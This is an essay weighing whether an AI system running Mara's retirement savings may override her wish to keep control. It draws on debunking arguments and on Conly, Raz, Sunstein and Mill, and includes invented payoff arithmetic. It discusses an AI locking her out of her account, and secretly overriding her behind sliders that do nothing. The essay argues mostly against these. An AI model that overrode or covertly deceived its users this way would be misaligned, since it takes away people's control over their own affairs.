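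In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, the philosopher Joshua Schechter argues that learning the origin of a desire or emotion can count against it, just as it can with a belief. For example, someone might learn that he wants to dance like a chicken because an entertainer hypnotised him at a party, or that he fears lizards because somebody slipped him a pill. For Schechter, information debunks a mental state when having that information makes the state less rational for that person. States that are neither rational nor irrational, such as headaches, therefore can't be debunked.

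Schechter thinks that learning about a belief's origins undermines it when the information removes any satisfying explanation of how the person came to get things right. An irrelevant cause alone does not undermine a belief. He once looked in his fridge because he was hungry and noticed that the bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but his belief about it was perfectly good. Now suppose he learns about Jupiter's moon Europa from an eminent astrobiologist, and later discovers that this astrobiologist enjoys misleading non-scientists. He then loses his good explanation of why his beliefs about Europa would be true, which was that an expert knew the facts and passed them on.

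A belief gets things right by being true. For other mental states, Schechter uses the word "fitting", which roughly means correct. Fear of bears is fitting only if bears are dangerous. With desires, the test depends on the kind of desire:

- An instrumental desire is fitting only if the means would work.
- A realizer desire is for something as a way of satisfying a more basic desire. Mara might want to be independent, for example, and see running her own savings as part of being independent. Such a desire is fitting only if it really is a good way of satisfying the more basic one.
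- An ultimate desire is much harder to test, because it serves no further desire.

If Mara wants control only as a means to a good pension, the origin of her desire hardly matters. The company can compare its system's returns with hers, and the comparison is just as informative whether she inherited the desire or learned it. The debunker needs the evolutionary explanation only if Mara wants control for its own sake, as many people in the experiments seemed to.

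Some philosophers, following David Hume, think that ultimate desires are neither rational nor irrational, so no story about their origin could discredit them. On this view, a man who wants to dance like a chicken for no further reason has an odd desire but not a mistaken one, however he acquired it. Schechter's account is compatible with this view, but he leans against it. He thinks it would be irrational to want, for its own sake, to build the fourth-largest ball of twine on the East Coast and keep it in fourth place. He also thinks that learning about the hypnotist would discredit the desire to dance, even in someone who wanted to do it "just because".

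Schechter suggests a few tests for whether an ultimate desire is fitting, without committing to any of them. They give different results for Mara.

On one test, the desire must authentically come from the person, or she must ratify it. A hypnotist's suggestion fails because it comes from outside and is put into someone who already has a character of his own. Evolved desires, by contrast, are much of what a person's character is made of. If they all counted as foreign, so would a parent's love for a child. (Whether Mara may go on ratifying her desire once she knows where it came from is a later question.)

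Another possible requirement is that satisfying the desire doesn't seriously harm the person. Whether Mara's desire meets it depends on how much she stands to lose, which we can't learn from the desire's origin. A third possibility is that a desire is fitting if and only if its object is good. In that case, the debunking of the desire is only as strong as the debunking of the belief that control is good.

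Schechter sketches an evolutionary argument against our basic motivations but doesn't think it ultimately works. He suspects there is a good explanation of how most of these motivations came to suit our situations.

His definition also limits what the company could do with a successful debunking. Information makes a desire less rational for the person who has it. If the system knows the evolutionary story and Mara doesn't, her desire is no less rational than before. If she learns it, she can respond in the ways Schechter lists, by giving the desire up, feeling it less strongly, or declining to act on it. These responses are Mara's to make, and none involves locking her out of her account.

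### Is there a self to be in control?

Another way to discredit the desire for control is to argue that it rests on an illusion. Steven Byrnes (2026) provides material for this argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, was looking for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into such a system. He concluded that our ordinary ideas of manipulation, agency and empowerment depend on a mistaken picture of free will.

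On Byrnes's account, we see people and animals as having an inner force that makes them unpredictable. When their unpredictable movements reliably lead to some result, we say that they want it. A man's hand may take many paths to his coffee, but he ends up drinking it. Our own minds seem to behave the same way, so we come to believe in what Byrnes calls the Active Self, which causes our actions and has no cause itself. On this view, we are empowered when this self gets what it wants. We are manipulated when something we do traces back to another person's free will instead of our own, as when Bob lies to someone about what a button does and gets them to press it.

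Everything in the brain has a cause. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, for example, and Byrnes writes that he might see himself as partly ghrelin's puppet. The more of these causes an observer can trace, the less room there seems to be for an Active Self. Byrnes worries that a very capable AI system would come to see people as just another thing controlled by circumstances, and that a desire not to manipulate them would then do little to restrain it.

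Someone could use this to argue against Mara that she wants her decisions to come from an uncaused self, that she has no such self, and that the company therefore can't take away the control she wants to keep, because she never had it. Unlike the evolutionary argument, this one doesn't depend on an off-track process, because it rests on the premise that what she wants doesn't exist. Byrnes raises a similar worry when he asks why he should go on wanting something that is part of a confused picture. He tentatively answers that "it all adds up to normality", but leaves the explanation for another time.

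In Mara's case, at least, there is a good explanation. Before the lockout, her money moves when she has thought about it and given an instruction, and afterwards it doesn't. A complete description of every cause in her brain would still include this difference. The people who paid a control premium were paying for a difference of this kind: whose choice the experimenters would carry out. The experimenters could provide that without a theory of the self. A person can also go on wanting something after correcting a false picture of it, as people who learn that the earth turns still want to see the sunrise.

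Some people may want control only if their choices are uncaused, and would lose that desire if they learned that all their choices have causes. But we could find out who they are only by explaining that choices have causes and seeing what they still wanted, and we couldn't infer Mara's answer from someone else's.

Byrnes's difficulty is more serious if the company never locks Mara out. Suppose the system instead talks to her every week for a year until she no longer wants the account. We need the distinction Byrnes could not define to say whether the system advised her or manipulated her. He points out that even plain facts can change what people want, and that we tend to call an influence "counsel" when we approve of it and "manipulation" when we don't. His argument therefore casts less doubt on the desire for control than on the distinction between persuading someone to give up control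 and taking it from her.

### What a successful debunking would leave

Even if the evolutionary argument works, and Mara has no justification for believing that control is good for its own sake, that doesn't establish step 2. Step 2 is a positive claim about value, that control has none apart from its outcomes, and Kahane describes debunking arguments as "purely negative". If a man believes it will rain tomorrow because of a coin toss, finding out about the coin gives him no reason to think it will stay dry.

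The debunker might say that this makes no practical difference, because we rightly ignore values we have no reason to believe in. Kahane partly supports this reply, because he sees little point in looking for a new defence of a belief once the intuition behind it has lost all its force. But he also thinks that partial influence removes only part of a belief's justification, and no one has shown more than partial influence in the case of control. It would then be reasonable to give control less weight than Mara does, but unreasonable to give it none.

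He adds that both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations. A company that earns fees by managing people's savings would find it convenient to believe that its customers' control is worth nothing in itself.

Kahane also argues that debunking of this sort presupposes objectivism, the view that things are valuable whether or not anyone values them. If our own deepest concerns make things valuable, natural selection can't have made those concerns mistaken. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, agrees that people who think our values determine what is valuable needn't worry about where those values came from. Kahane notes the odd result that a person could be rationally required to change her views about how to live simply because she had become an objectivist.

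This makes it hard for a designer to debunk the desire for control while building a system to give people what they want. If a larger pension is good for Mara because she wants it, then control is good for her for the same reason. Schechter's account is less restrictive, because a desire could fail to be authentically one's own even if no values were objective. Hypnosis, for example, would still discredit the desire to dance like a chicken. But, as we saw, it is doubtful that an evolved desire fails that test.

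### The same story about pleasure, safety and health

The closest precedent in philosophy for debunking control is an argument about accomplishment. The philosopher Roger Crisp defends hedonism, the view that only enjoyment is ultimately good for a person. Nozick's machine is a standard objection to this view, because most people want to write a novel, not just to feel as though they had written one. In *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, Fletcher (2007) describes Crisp's reply from his book *Reasons and the Good*. Crisp argues that hunter-gatherers who brought home more food would have received a larger share of it, along with esteem and status, so our belief that accomplishment is valuable in itself may be "a kind of collective bad faith" inherited from the unreflective habits of our ancestors. He makes a similar argument about authenticity, on the grounds that people who valued honesty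 were harder to deceive.

With "control" in place of "accomplishment", this is almost exactly the case against Mara. But Crisp is more cautious than the debunker of control. He concedes that the story alone is not enough to debunk accomplishment and claims only that it raises some doubt.

Fletcher objects that the evolutionary story works equally well against pleasure. Early humans who enjoyed eating and felt pain when injured were more likely to do what kept them alive. The same goes for intellectual pleasures, since people who enjoyed finding out about their surroundings would have understood them better. Evolution would also have favored people who *valued* pleasure, because they would have sought out more of these useful activities. If such a history casts doubt on accomplishment, it should cast the same doubt on enjoyment, which would leave Crisp's hedonism without support.

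The universal appeal of pleasure makes it easier to debunk, because we should expect a trait to be widespread if natural selection built it in. Kahane even suggests that the simplest way to debunk an evaluative tendency would be to show that it is innate. It therefore doesn't help to defend pleasure by noting that everyone seeks it, while some cultures care much less than others about individual achievement.

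The philosopher Sharon Street asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. It would have left few descendants. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) takes up this example and argues that our beliefs about pleasure and pain are perhaps the easiest of all to explain by evolution. He thinks beliefs about the value of fulfilling our desires are nearly as easy to explain. He considers it much harder to explain this way the views that a good life consists in ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths or celibate communion with God.

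The same reasoning undermines the claim that the AI system can get Mara a better result. A larger pension is better only because it will pay for food, heating, medical care and perhaps a trip to Italy, and spare her some worry. Safety, health, comfort and pleasure all have evolutionary explanations at least as good as the one for control. Their explanations may well be better, because it is fairly clear why animals avoid injury, whereas our ancestors may have benefited partly from merely feeling in control. A debunker who treats these values consistently will lose the standard for judging outcomes along with the value of control, and step 3 will then have no meaning. A system that trusted only the values without an evolutionary explanation might fail to protect Mara's pension or her health.

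Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who use debunking arguments to defend utilitarianism, once suggested that this would do no great harm, because if every theory of what is good for people can be debunked, debunking gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another. Kahane replies with the example of cult members who disagree about why their leader is so great, and then discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them. They can't just go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest. And if the debunker of control could go back to valuing pensions as before, Mara could go back to valuing control too.

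### Debunking everything at once

Two well-known arguments extend the same reasoning to whole areas of thought. Street argues that natural selection has influenced our values so thoroughly that objectivists must either say that selection favoured creatures who recognised objective values, which is implausible as biology, or admit that our values would match the objective ones only by an astonishing coincidence. She finds the resulting scepticism unbelievable and concludes that values are not objective.

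Richard Joyce's version applies only to morality. He argues that a full account of how our moral beliefs evolved would not need to assume that any of them were true, so we have no grounds for holding them. He suggests that we might keep morality as a useful fiction.

Neither conclusion helps the case against Mara. If Street is right, what people value determines what is valuable, and it no longer matters that Mara's desire for control evolved. If Joyce is right, we have no grounds for any moral belief, including the belief that the system is permitted to override her. Step 4 would then be as unjustified as the belief that she has a right to object to it.

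Another objection, from Crisp, is that an argument this general would defeat itself, since belief in its premises must in the end rest on some principle that we accept as self-evident. Vavova has a related objection to demanding independent proof of our values. We can check our eyes against our ears, but we can't show that our senses as a whole are reliable without using any of them. If beliefs need independent proof of that kind, we must also give up our beliefs about tables and chairs, for a reason that isn't specific to evolution.

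Vavova thinks a debunker who relies on science does better to offer evidence that particular beliefs are mistaken. It is hard to see what such evidence would look like for the desire for control. To show that this desire leads people away from what is really good for them, the debunker would first need to know what is good for them, and would have to take that from an outcome standard that is open to the same attack.

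### Could pleasure be an exception?

The debunker could avoid all this by showing that pleasure and pain resist debunking, while control does not. De Lazari-Radek and Singer have tried to show the part about pleasure, for a different purpose. They hold that evolutionary explanations debunk our favouritism towards ourselves and our families, but not the principle that everyone's good counts equally, because believing it would have hurt our ancestors' chances of survival. But the principle has no content without some account of what is good for people.

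In *Evolution and utilitarianism*, Jaquet (2018) quotes their later defence of pleasure. They argue that the way pain feels already moves us to avoid it. Our ancestors would have gained nothing by also believing that pain is bad, so natural selection can't be the reason we believe it. They contrast this with the belief that incest is wrong, which could have helped people resist a temptation.

Jaquet doubts the contrast. Masochists and ascetics show that the feelings don't always move people in the usual way, and most people avoid incest out of disgust, without needing a belief. He also points out that a belief can be a by-product of selection. Selection could have given us a dislike of pain, which then led us to believe that pain is bad. The belief would still have an off-track cause.

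Even if the defence succeeded, it would also apply to control. According to Leotti and colleagues, people find control rewarding in itself. A creature that already enjoys being in control gains nothing by also believing that control is good, so by the same reasoning natural selection can't explain that belief either.

Kahane finds a similar problem with other defences of the belief that pain is bad. Someone might say that this belief survives rational reflection, but many people would say the same of the belief that they should run their own lives. Some philosophers start by assuming that pain is bad, and then observe that evolution happened to lead us to the truth by making us avoid pain. If that is legitimate, one could equally start by assuming that control is good.

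*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain* (Bramble 2017) offers the debunker's most promising defence, because it may apply to pain and not to control. Bramble suggests that animals hated pain from the start, perhaps because its badness is so obvious that even simple creatures can't miss it. Natural selection then favoured animals that happened to feel pain when they were injured, since they would keep away from whatever hurt them. On the usual story, by contrast, injuries were painful from the start and animals evolved to hate the pain. If Bramble is right, we hate pain because it is bad, and our belief that it is bad tracks the truth. The desire for control doesn't seem to need a similar explanation, since the usefulness of control would be enough to explain why animals came to want it.

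This argument is ingenious but very speculative. Bramble admits that pain and the hatred of it may have evolved together, because hating one warning signal is more efficient than developing a separate aversion to every danger, and that this would debunk the belief that pain is bad. He finds this explanation implausible because pain doesn't seem like an arbitrary signal, but feels as though it deserves to be hated. But Kahane points out that knowing what pain is like is compatible with a debunking explanation of our belief that it is bad. Katz (2008), commenting on Joyce, thinks neuroscience might one day confirm that our judgements about pleasure and suffering respond to something real and deep in our biology. For now, the debunker can say at most that pain might be an exception.

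If Bramble is right, the outcome standard still applies, but much more narrowly. Pleasure and pain still count, but health, safety and money count only for their effect on how Mara feels. The company would have to count her enjoyment of running the account and her distress at losing it, possibly over decades. It would need to show that the larger pension would make her life more pleasant overall, which is much harder than showing that the system earns better returns.

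Jaquet defends pleasure differently. He treats morality as objective but holds that each person's own good depends on her attitudes. If so, pain is bad for Mara because she dislikes it, and there is no independent fact about her good that evolution could have led her to get wrong. He supports this by quoting Peter Railton's view that what is good for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. This fully protects the desire for pleasure from debunking, but it also protects the desire for control. Mara wants a comfortable retirement and wants to manage her own money, and on this view neither desire counts for less because it evolved.

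## If control is only a means, may better results replace it?

Suppose the debunker is right about step 2 after all, and control has only instrumental value. The value to Mara of managing her own savings then depends only on its effects, such as the pension it produces, what she learns and how she feels. This assumption strongly favours the case for override. If control is only a means to a good life, it seems sensible to switch when a better means becomes available.

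### Mill's argument from knowledge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic instrumental reason for leaving people alone. Mill argued that each person cares more about his own well-being, and knows far more about his own feelings and circumstances, than anyone else does. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong about the person in question. For example, an official might believe that nobody aged 58 should hold risky shares, without knowing that a particular saver also owns two flats.

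This reason depends on outsiders knowing little, and an AI system with access to Mara's records may have a great deal of information about her. In his reply to Sunstein for the Cosmos Institute, Brendan McCord agrees that AI changes how much outsiders can know. A system may have a more accurate record of people's medical history than they remember, and of their recurring mistakes than they admit. If people should choose for themselves only because they know best, the case for letting them choose weakens as such systems improve.

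Mill's argument has several parts, however. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Against Autonomy*, a review of the book of that name, notes that he never said people are the best judges of their own interests. He said that they know their own circumstances best and care most about how their lives go, and he may also have assumed that they are good at choosing the means to their ends. AI threatens the claim about knowledge, and psychologists had already cast doubt on the assumption about means, but neither affects the claim about who cares most. A system could know everything about Mara's finances and still steer her into the company's most expensive funds, and knowing her weak points would make this easier.

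To defeat the whole argument, a system must be well informed, good at choosing means, and reliably run for Mara's benefit. Step 3 takes all three conditions for granted.

### The case for coercion

The philosopher Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) makes the fullest case for overriding people for their own good. She thinks autonomy has some value, but not enough to make up for what people lose by choosing badly. She starts with a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he won't believe a warning, she would grab his arm. She thinks many everyday situations are essentially the same, because people do themselves grave harm only through an error in thinking.

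She finds the gentler options inadequate. Education has not stopped people from taking up smoking. High prices and cheaper insurance for non-smokers help, but when she wrote, about 20% of American adults still smoked, and most of them probably wished they didn't. She thinks nudges manipulate people and still leave the bad option open. So she would have governments remove such options by banning cigarettes, limiting restaurant portions, capping personal debt and making people save more.

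Conly's position is a form of weak paternalism, because she wants these laws to serve people's own long-term goals. A law must promote a goal people already have, be effective, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and work at least as efficiently as any other measure. She counts the feelings of the people whose choices it restricts as a major drawback. She separates acceptable from unacceptable paternalism only by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Other proposed tests, such as whether someone is informed or acting voluntarily, seem to her to be matters of degree.

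If control is only a means, Mara is knowingly choosing the worse means to a comfortable retirement, and her case begins to resemble that of Conly's smokers.

AI also strengthens Conly's reply to two standard objections. One is that coercion applies the same rule to people in different situations. The Dish's *The Nanny State’s #1 Fan* (2013) quotes Sunstein's complaint that Conly underestimates how much people differ. Some people eat a lot because they lack willpower, and others because they love food. Some spend now because of a bias towards the present, and others because of their age or financial situation. A law against large portions restricts everyone, but a system with detailed records could intervene only with the people who are making a mistake.

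The other objection is that a paternalistic law needs penalties. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether a state may condemn and punish people merely for being imprudent. Jailing a cigarette manufacturer for supplying willing customers is also awkward. The review suggests that a paternalist could replace punishment with a technical fix, such as a car that won't start until the driver fastens the seatbelt. Locking Mara out of her account is such a fix.

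But Conly's argument is harder to apply to AI in one respect. She denies that human irrationality justifies giving one group power over others, because everyone reasons badly in much the same ways. She therefore wants an elected government to pass laws that protect everyone, including legislators, from these shared weaknesses. An AI system that reasons better than everyone would not be people's equal in this way, and nobody elected the company that runs Mara's account. Conly's case for coercive laws would need a further argument to justify giving a private company the same power.

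Hospitals provide the hardest cases for Conly. Competent patients have the right to refuse treatment even when refusing will kill them. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy because it could make them infertile. The same review expresses doubt that anyone who judges only by consequences can justify this right. Conly could answer that these patients care about something more than their health, so treating them by force would not serve their goals. This answer is reasonable, but it protects patients only if their doctors have understood those goals correctly. Patients' actual right also protects those whose doctors think they are making a mistake.

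### An authority that serves the people under it

Conly asks when someone may interfere. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's in the first place. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it do what they already have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the parts of this view:

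- The normal justification thesis: a person is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her if she treats the authority's directives as binding than if she tries to follow those reasons directly.
- The dependence thesis: the authority should base its directives on those same reasons.
- The preemption thesis: a directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons, instead of adding one more reason to the scale.
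- The independence condition: the matter must be one on which complying well with her reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

Mara has reasons to want an income that will last, to avoid risks she couldn't recover from, and perhaps to keep her money out of companies she disapproves of. If the system takes all these reasons into account and does better than she would, it passes the first test. It would gain authority only over the decisions it made better than she would, so it might have authority over her choice of funds but not over where she lives.

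The independence condition is Raz's exception. A team of government psychologists might pick better friends for Alf than he would, but it would still be better for Alf to choose his own. According to *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017), the condition is mainly meant to recognise the value of autonomy, which for Raz means partly creating one's own moral world through projects, commitments and relationships. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing important by leaving the matter to the board. But if deciding it were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might lack authority over her there.

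If debunking shows that control is only a means, this exception no longer protects any choice, because deciding for oneself can never be more important than deciding well. Alf might learn something by choosing his own friends, or grow closer to people he had found himself, but these are good results, and the normal justification thesis already covers them if we include long-term results. A good enough system could then have authority over Alf's friendships, and over people's marriages, careers and religions, as easily as over Mara's funds. Anyone who is sure that Alf should choose his own friends, even if he chooses somewhat worse, has a reason to reject step 2.

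Stephen Darwall's objection to Raz closely resembles Mara's situation. A client would do better by following her financial adviser's instructions than by making her own investment decisions, so under the normal justification thesis the adviser seems to have authority over her. Yet the adviser has no standing to demand that she obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies on Raz's behalf. The adviser may be giving only conditional recommendations, which the client can ignore because she is free not to pursue more money. Or the independence condition may apply, because it is more important that she organise her own life than that she invest well. Someone who has debunked control can't use the second reply. They can still use the first, but it helps Mara only if she is willing to accept a smaller pension.

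Even if the system passed every test, its authority would not give the company permission to lock Mara out. Philosophers distinguish the power to impose a duty from the liberty to enforce it by coercion, and Raz's account concerns the duty. Mara might have a duty to follow the system's instructions even if the company had no permission to force her to.

It is also unclear whether an authority can be legitimate when everyone recognises it except the person under it. Kirby finds two incompatible answers in Raz's work. In some places Raz holds that people must be able to know who has authority over them, and that their own judgement directs them to recognise it. If so, the system has no authority over Mara until she believes it meets the conditions. Once she believed this, she could delegate to it, and nobody would need to override her unless she lacked the will to follow through. In other places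 Raz seems to allow authority over people who don't recognise it. Only the second answer supports step 4, and Kirby argues that accepting it means giving up Raz's claim that people under authority still rely on their own judgement.

### Correct the bias, keep the right to refuse

Sunstein shares many of the debunker's premises. He judges policies by their effects on human welfare, thinks people make predictable mistakes, and expects AI to help. He even says the case for freedom of choice is "only a presumption", which evidence could overcome, but he usually stops well short of calling for people's choices to be overridden.

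Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2025) discusses Choice Engines, which use some information about a person to recommend what she should choose. Retirement saving is one of its main examples. The simplest engine would offer Mara a menu of suitable plans. A moderately paternalistic one would put obstacles in front of high-fee plans, such as a warning, extra clicks or a question asking whether she was sure. A highly paternalistic one would allow only the plan it rated best for her, which is roughly what the lockout does.

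Sunstein is most concerned about the mistake of present bias, which is giving too little weight to one's own future. He cites research on American car buyers, who treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents of the car's price. When a bias like this is common and expensive, he thinks a mandate may be justified. Elsewhere, he adds that the argument for coercion is stronger when all or most choosers err.

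Sunstein's main reason for caution is that people differ, so a measure that helps on average may help the wrong people. Calorie labels, for example, seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on those who struggle with it. Some people would pay not to receive reports on their home energy use. A Choice Engine could adapt to each person, but Sunstein warns that it might rely on a few crude facts such as age and income. Language models also show some human biases and may have other, unnoticed ones. The people who design an engine may also want to exploit its users, for example by enrolling workers in expensive funds while claiming to help them.

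A person's refusal may also be informative. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons. He adds that people make choices about whether to choose, and that others should be inclined to respect a person's preference not to decide. The same principle seems to favour Mara, who would rather make her own decision.

Most of these are reasons to keep a safeguard against error. The right to refuse can prevent serious harm when the system is wrong, and does little harm otherwise. The milder conclusion therefore depends on AI remaining fallible. If an engine adapted to each person, had no biases of its own and worked only for its users, most of Sunstein's reasons for letting people refuse would be much weaker. Anyone who wants to keep the right to refuse however good the technology becomes will need a reason that doesn't depend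 on welfare.

### A right that people stop using

Writing for the Cosmos Institute, McCord objects that people who rely on Choice Engines for years will lose the judgement they need to refuse them. He describes this loss as a ratchet. Each time the engine does better than a person would have, deferring to it again becomes more reasonable. The person then gets less practice at choosing, so the engine's advantage grows and deferring becomes more reasonable still.

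McCord takes the idea from Mill, who thought that people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. The strongest figures he cites come from Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams they took without it. This is good evidence that help can interfere with learning. It is weaker evidence about a woman of 58 who already knows how to manage her money, and weaker still about whether people's judgement about how to live fades in the same way.

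For McCord, losing this judgement means losing one's freedom. We have assumed that control is only a means, so that loss of freedom doesn't count in itself, but the practical consequences of losing judgement do. If Mara can no longer tell a good fund from a bad one, she won't notice when the company changes the system to favour its own products.

*Twilight Nudges*, in The New Republic, quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's wish to be made "a better chooser". Antipaternalists use the term "boosts" for measures that help people choose better. A boost might teach workers about investing, for example, whereas Sunstein would enrol them automatically in a pension plan. Conly's doubts about education apply to boosts too, but a boost has one advantage over both override and a Choice Engine, because it can help people make better decisions when no system is there to decide for them.

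### Mara's choice in numbers

Some arithmetic makes it easier to compare these options. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose points measure how well Mara's retirement goes, taking everything into account:

- Her own choice yields 60 points.
- The system's choice yields 70 when it is right and 20 when it is wrong.
- The frustration of being overridden costs her 4.

If the system is wrong 10% of the time, override yields:

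0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 − 4 = 61 points

This is slightly better than leaving her alone. At an error rate of 15%, override yields only 58.5 points, which is worse. The break-even error rate is 12%, so Mara would do better without interference even from a system that was right seven times out of eight.

Now suppose the system only advises her. She can refuse, so there is no frustration to subtract. At the 10% error rate, its recommendation is worth 65 points on average if she takes it, and her own choice is still worth 60 if she doesn't. If x is the chance that she accepts, advice yields:

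60 + 5x points

This beats the 61 points from overriding her whenever x is greater than 0.2. The company can therefore do more good by persuading her slightly more than 20% of the time than by overriding her every time.

A more accurate system makes override look better, but by less than one might expect:

| System's error rate | Override yields | Advice does better if she accepts it more than |
|---|---|---|
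| 0% | 66 | 60% of the time |
| 5% | 63.5 | 47% of the time |
| 10% | 61 | 20% of the time |
| 12% | 60 | 0% of the time |
| 15% | 58.5 | Always better, even if she never accepts |

Even a system that never made a mistake should advise Mara rather than override her if she would listen more than 60% of the time. But if she ignored nearly everything it said, override would score higher at low error rates. With a 10% error rate and a 10% chance of acceptance, advice yields 60.5 points, half a point less than override. So the instrumental case against override can fail, and it is weakest for people who are least likely to accept advice.

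The formula assumes that Mara is just as likely to accept bad advice as good. If she can spot some of the system's mistakes, advice does better. Suppose she accepts half of its good recommendations but only a fifth of its bad ones. Advice then yields 63.7 points, compared with 62.5 if she accepted half of each. This would be an example of Sunstein's point about refusals. If she accepted bad recommendations more often than good ones, advice would do worse than if she accepted both at the same rate.

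### What the averages leave out

Mara's distress at being overridden is a bad result even if her desire for control is a relic of evolution, so debunking the desire doesn't justify dropping the 4 points for frustration. A man with an irrational fear of lifts still suffers if someone pushes him into one. At a 10% error rate, override gains her only 5 points before we subtract her distress, so it would leave her worse off if her distress came to more than that. We can't work out from the nursing-home and retirement-home studies how large her distress would be, but Schulz's finding that residents declined after he took control away from them is a reason not to assume that it would be small or brief.

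The company could avoid this loss by overriding Mara secretly while showing her sliders that change nothing. As long as she didn't find out, she would average 65 points at the 10% error rate. That is more than she would get from open override, and at least as many as from advice she was equally likely to follow whether it was good or bad. Someone who values control only as a means can object that she might find out, or that other customers would stop trusting the company. These objections are sensible, but they wouldn't apply if the deception were certain to succeed. Many people will think it would still wrong Mara, which suggests they don't regard her control as only a means.

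Averages also hide what happens to individual people. Suppose the company overrides 1,000 customers exactly like Mara and is wrong 10% of the time. Nine hundred of them gain 6 points each and the other hundred lose 44 each, so the average rises by one point. The company could report that overriding its customers had improved their retirements, and this would be true on average.

McCord's ratchet would change the comparison over time. Suppose that after ten years of following the system's advice, Mara has lost some of her skill, and her own choices now yield 50 points instead of 60. Override would then beat leaving her alone as long as the system was wrong less than 32% of the time, compared with 12% at the start. The case for override would be stronger even if the system had not improved, because its help led to her decline. A proper instrumental calculation has to count that decline as a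 harm of the earlier help. Otherwise, a company could make its customers dependent and then cite that dependence as a reason to override them.

By the same measure, an investing course that raised Mara's own results from 60 to 62 would help her more than override at a 10% error rate, and she would not need the system.

### When override would be justified

Even if control is only a means, then, an AI should not override Mara's decision unless its error rate is low and every milder measure that might have worked has failed. The error rate has to be low for people in her position and for the particular decision at stake. How anyone could establish that rate is a separate problem. Milder measures include advice, warnings, defaults, delegation she can take back, and help with choosing better.

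These conditions are most likely to hold when someone is about to do herself serious and irreversible harm, the relevant facts are simple, and nobody disputes what she is trying to achieve. Conly's antifreeze drinker is a clear case. He wants a sports drink but is about to swallow poison, and he has already ignored a warning. Stopping him takes a few seconds and leaves him free to drink anything else.

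Mara could face a similar situation if she were about to send all her savings to a fraudster posing as her bank. Suppose this would leave her with 5 points and the other numbers stayed the same. Override would still yield 61 at the 10% error rate, while advice would yield 5 + 60x, so a warning would have to work more than 93% of the time to do as well. The case for blocking the payment is strong, at least until someone can check who will receive it. A two-day hold might be enough, and would return the decision to her once she had the facts.

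Some limits could be justified in advance. Sunstein suggests that the law might restrict "dominated" options, which are no better than some alternative in any respect and worse in at least one. If two funds hold the same investments and offer the same service, but one charges three times as much, removing the expensive one is unlikely to hurt anybody. He would allow this only when an option is clearly dominated. Most of Mara's choices are not like that, because they involve trading risk against return, or income now against income later.

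Her ordinary refusal to hand over the account meets few of the conditions. She could lose 10 points at most, the loss would build up over years, and she could change her mind at any time. The company has only offered to take over the account and hasn't tried the milder measures. It could start by sending her a recommendation.

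## What would people want if they were fully informed?

The points in Mara's example measured how well her retirement goes, but we still need a standard for awarding them. Many philosophers would use what Mara herself would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well, since her present wishes may rest on ignorance or confusion. On this view, her life goes better for her when it satisfies these idealised preferences.

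Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two cases that show why the correction seems necessary. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple, but would love it if he tried it. In both cases, what the person wants differs from what would be good for them. Sobel traces the idea to Mill, who held that the better of two things for a person is the one she would prefer if she were fully acquainted with both.

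This approach takes Mara's own concerns as the standard, so the company can't simply announce that money matters more than independence. But it allows the company to argue that her present wishes are mistaken. A debunker will hope that Mara would no longer desire control if she knew where that desire came from.

### Does the desire survive the facts?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, for finding out which desires are irrational. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that a person draws on the accepted science of the day, other facts for which there is public evidence, and logic. She then repeatedly and vividly pictures all of this information that could affect the desire. Nobody tells her what she ought to want. The desire is irrational if it would fade under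 this treatment and rational if it would survive.

The repetition matters because Brandt thought people acquire many desires by conditioning. A man who was once bitten by a dog may know that his neighbour's spaniel is harmless and still cross the road to avoid it. He may have to picture the harmless spaniel many times before the aversion weakens.

Brandt listed four marks of a mistaken desire. Each could apply to Mara:

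- The desire depends on a false belief. Mara might want to keep the account because she thinks she earns more than the system would.
- Other people instilled it, and experience of the thing itself would not have produced it. Her parents might have praised independence and sneered at anyone who accepted help.
- It generalises from untypical examples. One crooked broker might have put her off every kind of adviser.
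- Early deprivation exaggerated it. A girl who had no say in anything at home might grow up wanting a say in everything.

If one of these four explains why Mara refused, it would be good for her to find out. But she has no false belief about the returns, and the other three concern accidents of upbringing or personal history. A desire that natural selection gave to nearly everyone is not such an accident. Upbringing also can't fully explain the desire for control, since the pigeons and monkeys preferred having options without being taught to.

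The evolutionary story is itself a fact, so Mara would have to think about it during the therapy. It might weaken her desire, especially if she had seen the desire as a special insight into how to live, but it need not. People who learn why human beings evolved to like sugar usually go on liking ice cream, because they have learned nothing new about ice cream. Similarly, Mara wouldn't learn from the story about her ancestors that managing her savings is duller, riskier or more expensive than she thought.

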